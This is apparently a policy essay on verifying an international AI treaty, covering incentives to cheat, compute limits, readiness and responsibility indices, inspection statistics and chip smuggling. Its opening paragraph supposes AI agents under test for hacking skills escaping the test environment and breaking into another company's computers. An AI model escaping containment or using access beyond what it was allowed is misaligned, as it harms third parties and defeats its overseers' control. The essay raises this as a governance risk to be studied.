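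A breach may also be unintended. For example, AI agents that a company is testing for hacking skills could get out of the test environment and break into another company's computers.

If an agreement obliged the company's government to prevent such intrusions, the government would have failed even though no official took a bribe or decided to cheat. The best predictor would probably be how well the company isolated and monitored its agents. This differs from South Korea's undeclared nuclear experiments, which the government blamed on its scientists, because those scientists knew what they were doing. An agreement would need to specify how much care a state must take over its companies' systems, and to distinguish accidents that a state reports from those it conceals.

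A limit on computing power doesn't stop researchers from finding better training methods, so the most capable model that a company can lawfully train will keep improving. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given result every year, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would achieve after two years what originally took 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, about the amount used to train DeepSeek-R1. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research for this reason, and would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations. But a new training method may exist only in a few files and a few people's heads. Outsiders would seldom discover violations of this kind, so a state's treaty record will hardly ever include them.

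Defecting first could also bring much larger gains than breaking most earlier agreements. Suppose a government thinks it has a chance *w* of completing a forbidden system before anyone finds out. It would gain *G* if it succeeded and lose *L* if caught. Cheating is then worthwhile when

*w* × *G* > (1 − *w*) × *L*

The gain must be more than four times the loss if *w* is one in five, but only greater than the loss if *w* is one in two. A government that expects advanced AI to bring lasting military superiority may put *G* so high that even a small chance of success seems worth taking. It may also cheat because it thinks a rival is about to. Corruption might affect *w*, since a badly run project is more likely to fail or leak, but it has no obvious connection with how much a government expects to gain.

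The prospect of large gains also weakens the main reason Finke gives for states to comply, which is to keep a reputation for honoring their promises. Finke points out that this reputation is worth most to a state that expects to go on trading with others, and that advanced AI might make such trade less valuable.

Leaders might still prefer an agreement if they thought everyone would lose the race. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both saw an advantage in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They think a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers have a similar shared understanding. American and Chinese leaders' beliefs about the dangers of AI may therefore predict their conduct better than any of the scores. Leaders have reasons to misstate those beliefs,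 which are hard to observe, but the beliefs are at least connected to the decision an agreement would try to influence.

### Readiness, responsibility and export lists

Several organisations already score countries on AI itself. Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues compared five of these measures in *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?* The measures cover topics including skills, government services, investment and internet access. They agreed closely, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.93, and one common factor accounted for about 76 per cent of the variation.

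Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently a set of scores ranks the same countries. If there are *k* standardised scores and their average correlation is *r*,

alpha = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With five scores, an alpha of 0.93 implies an average correlation of about 0.73. If every pair had that correlation, the common factor would account for (1 + 4 × 0.73) / 5, or about 78 per cent, of the variation. This is close to the published figure, so the two statistics are largely the same finding. A negotiator who consulted all five measures would mostly be measuring the same quality five times, much as with the CPI and the Worldwide Governance Indicators.

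That quality is capability, which Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues separate from governance, diplomatic influence and power. They found only small and uncertain effects when they tested whether greater readiness leads to better governance or more influence. Readiness has the same drawback as state capacity in general, since it would help a country run either an AI regulator or a secret project.

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring whether governments do what they promise. It scored 135 countries and jurisdictions on how they govern AI, using evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. Of these, 126 had made some commitment, but the average score was about 35 out of 100. Researchers found evidence of implementation in 55 per cent of cases where a country had an active policy or law, and in 45 per cent of such cases in the Global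 South. Only 28 countries had independent oversight bodies.

These details would be more useful to a negotiator than the overall score. Whether a country has a working oversight body directly affects its ability to license training runs, whereas the overall score also reflects workers' rights, gender and local languages. Robert Opp of the United Nations Development Programme writes in a foreword that a low score often means a lack of money and technical staff. If so, it identifies states that would need help to comply. But the index does not assess companies. It was also designed around human rights rather than limits on computing power, so a government could earn a high score for protecting citizens from biased software while secretly training a forbidden model.

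American export rules sort countries differently, partly by membership in four export control regimes whose members restrict sales of nuclear, chemical and biological, missile and other military technology. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department used its country groups to decide which destinations needed a licence for advanced AI chips. Membership is a sensible basis for judging customs controls, because members are supposed to have working export laws.

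The groups also reflect American foreign policy. Taiwan cannot join the clubs, but the rules treated it as a partner. India was in a favoured group although it belongs to neither the NPT nor the Nuclear Suppliers Group. China belongs to the latter, yet its buyers needed licences, as did buyers in the UAE, which Washington listed as a concern over missile technology. The categories can also change quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule giving 18 partners the freest access to AI chips, and in May the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule. Such a list shows whom the United States trusts at a given moment. It can't be used to assess the United States itself, and China would be unlikely to accept it as the basis for a joint agreement.

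### How inspection changes the need to predict

Good inspections would make forecasts less important, because the other parties could act on what they found. Suppose that *p* is the estimated chance that a state is cheating and *d* is the chance that an inspection would catch it. If inspectors never accuse an honest state by mistake, a clean inspection changes the estimate to

*p* × (1 − *d*) / (*p* × (1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

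The table applies this to two states, one of which planners trust much more than the other.

| Estimated chance of cheating beforehand | After a clean inspection that catches 80% of cheats | After a clean inspection that catches 20% of cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 8% |
| 30% | 8% | 26% |

The better inspection shrinks the gap between the two states from 20 percentage points to about 6, so the accuracy of the initial estimates matters much less. The weaker inspection still leaves a gap of about 17 points, so planners have to rely mostly on those estimates.

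An AI agreement would probably have inspections of both kinds. Large data centres are fairly easy to find because they use a lot of electricity and need thousands of specialised chips from a few suppliers, although the smuggling estimates suggest many chips are already unaccounted for. Forbidden research would be much harder to detect. The parties would therefore depend most on forecasts about secret research, where corruption scores and treaty records are least useful.

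Inspectors could repeat this calculation so that every clean visit, late report or refused request changed a state's rating. A running rating would reflect conduct under the agreement itself and be more up to date than a yearly index. It would also be open to political pressure. The IAEA's Board was lenient with South Korea after the United States spoke up for it. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would put the United States and China on its governing council, and either might treat a falling rating as a reason to leave. Publishing the inspectors' findings and letting each party draw its own conclusions might avoid some of these problems.

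In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues offer some evidence about which agreements get strong inspections. They scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on six features, including inspectors' access and whether inspections happen automatically. START I (58.7) and New START (56.8), which limited American and Russian or Soviet long-range weapons, scored highest, followed by the INF treaty on medium-range missiles (53.7) and the Iran deal (48.8). The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.8. The team chose the features' weights itself during a two-day research event, so the broad pattern matters more than the exact figures.

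Wan and colleagues argue that politics explains the exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does. The United States and the Soviet Union had equal reason to demand inspections and equal ability to insist on them, while agreements among many states tend to have weaker inspections. This somewhat supports building an AI agreement around the United States and China. But Wan and colleagues expect AI developers to accept reporting duties more readily than deep access to their systems and training data.

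The four best-verified agreements have a less encouraging record. START I ran its full term. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018. It left the INF treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty lapsed in February 2026 without a replacement. Strong inspections can reveal a breach but can't keep a state in an agreement, so planners would still have to track election platforms and past withdrawals.

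### Where an integrity score still helps

The case for keeping the Corruption Perceptions Index is that it is free, covers 182 countries and territories, and has a published margin of error. In Transparency International's *How the new Corruption Perceptions Index reframes business strategy*, Martini and Bechtel advise companies to combine it with expert analysis and their own audits, and to check partners more carefully where conditions are getting worse.

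An AI inspectorate could use it in much the same way. A low score would be a reason to look more closely at a country's customs service, rotate the inspectors who work there, or require two independent signatures on a licence. The scores could also help the parties decide where to fund training. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, lists differences in governance capacity among the obstacles to cooperation on AI, so Chinese and Western negotiators might agree on this kind of help fairly easily.

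Even for smuggling, other evidence will often be better than a corruption score. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Differences in record-keeping may explain part of the gap, but the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Malaysia scores 52 on the corruption index, ten points above the world average, so a planner who checked only countries with low scores would have overlooked it. The customs figures give inspectors a specific route and product to investigate first.
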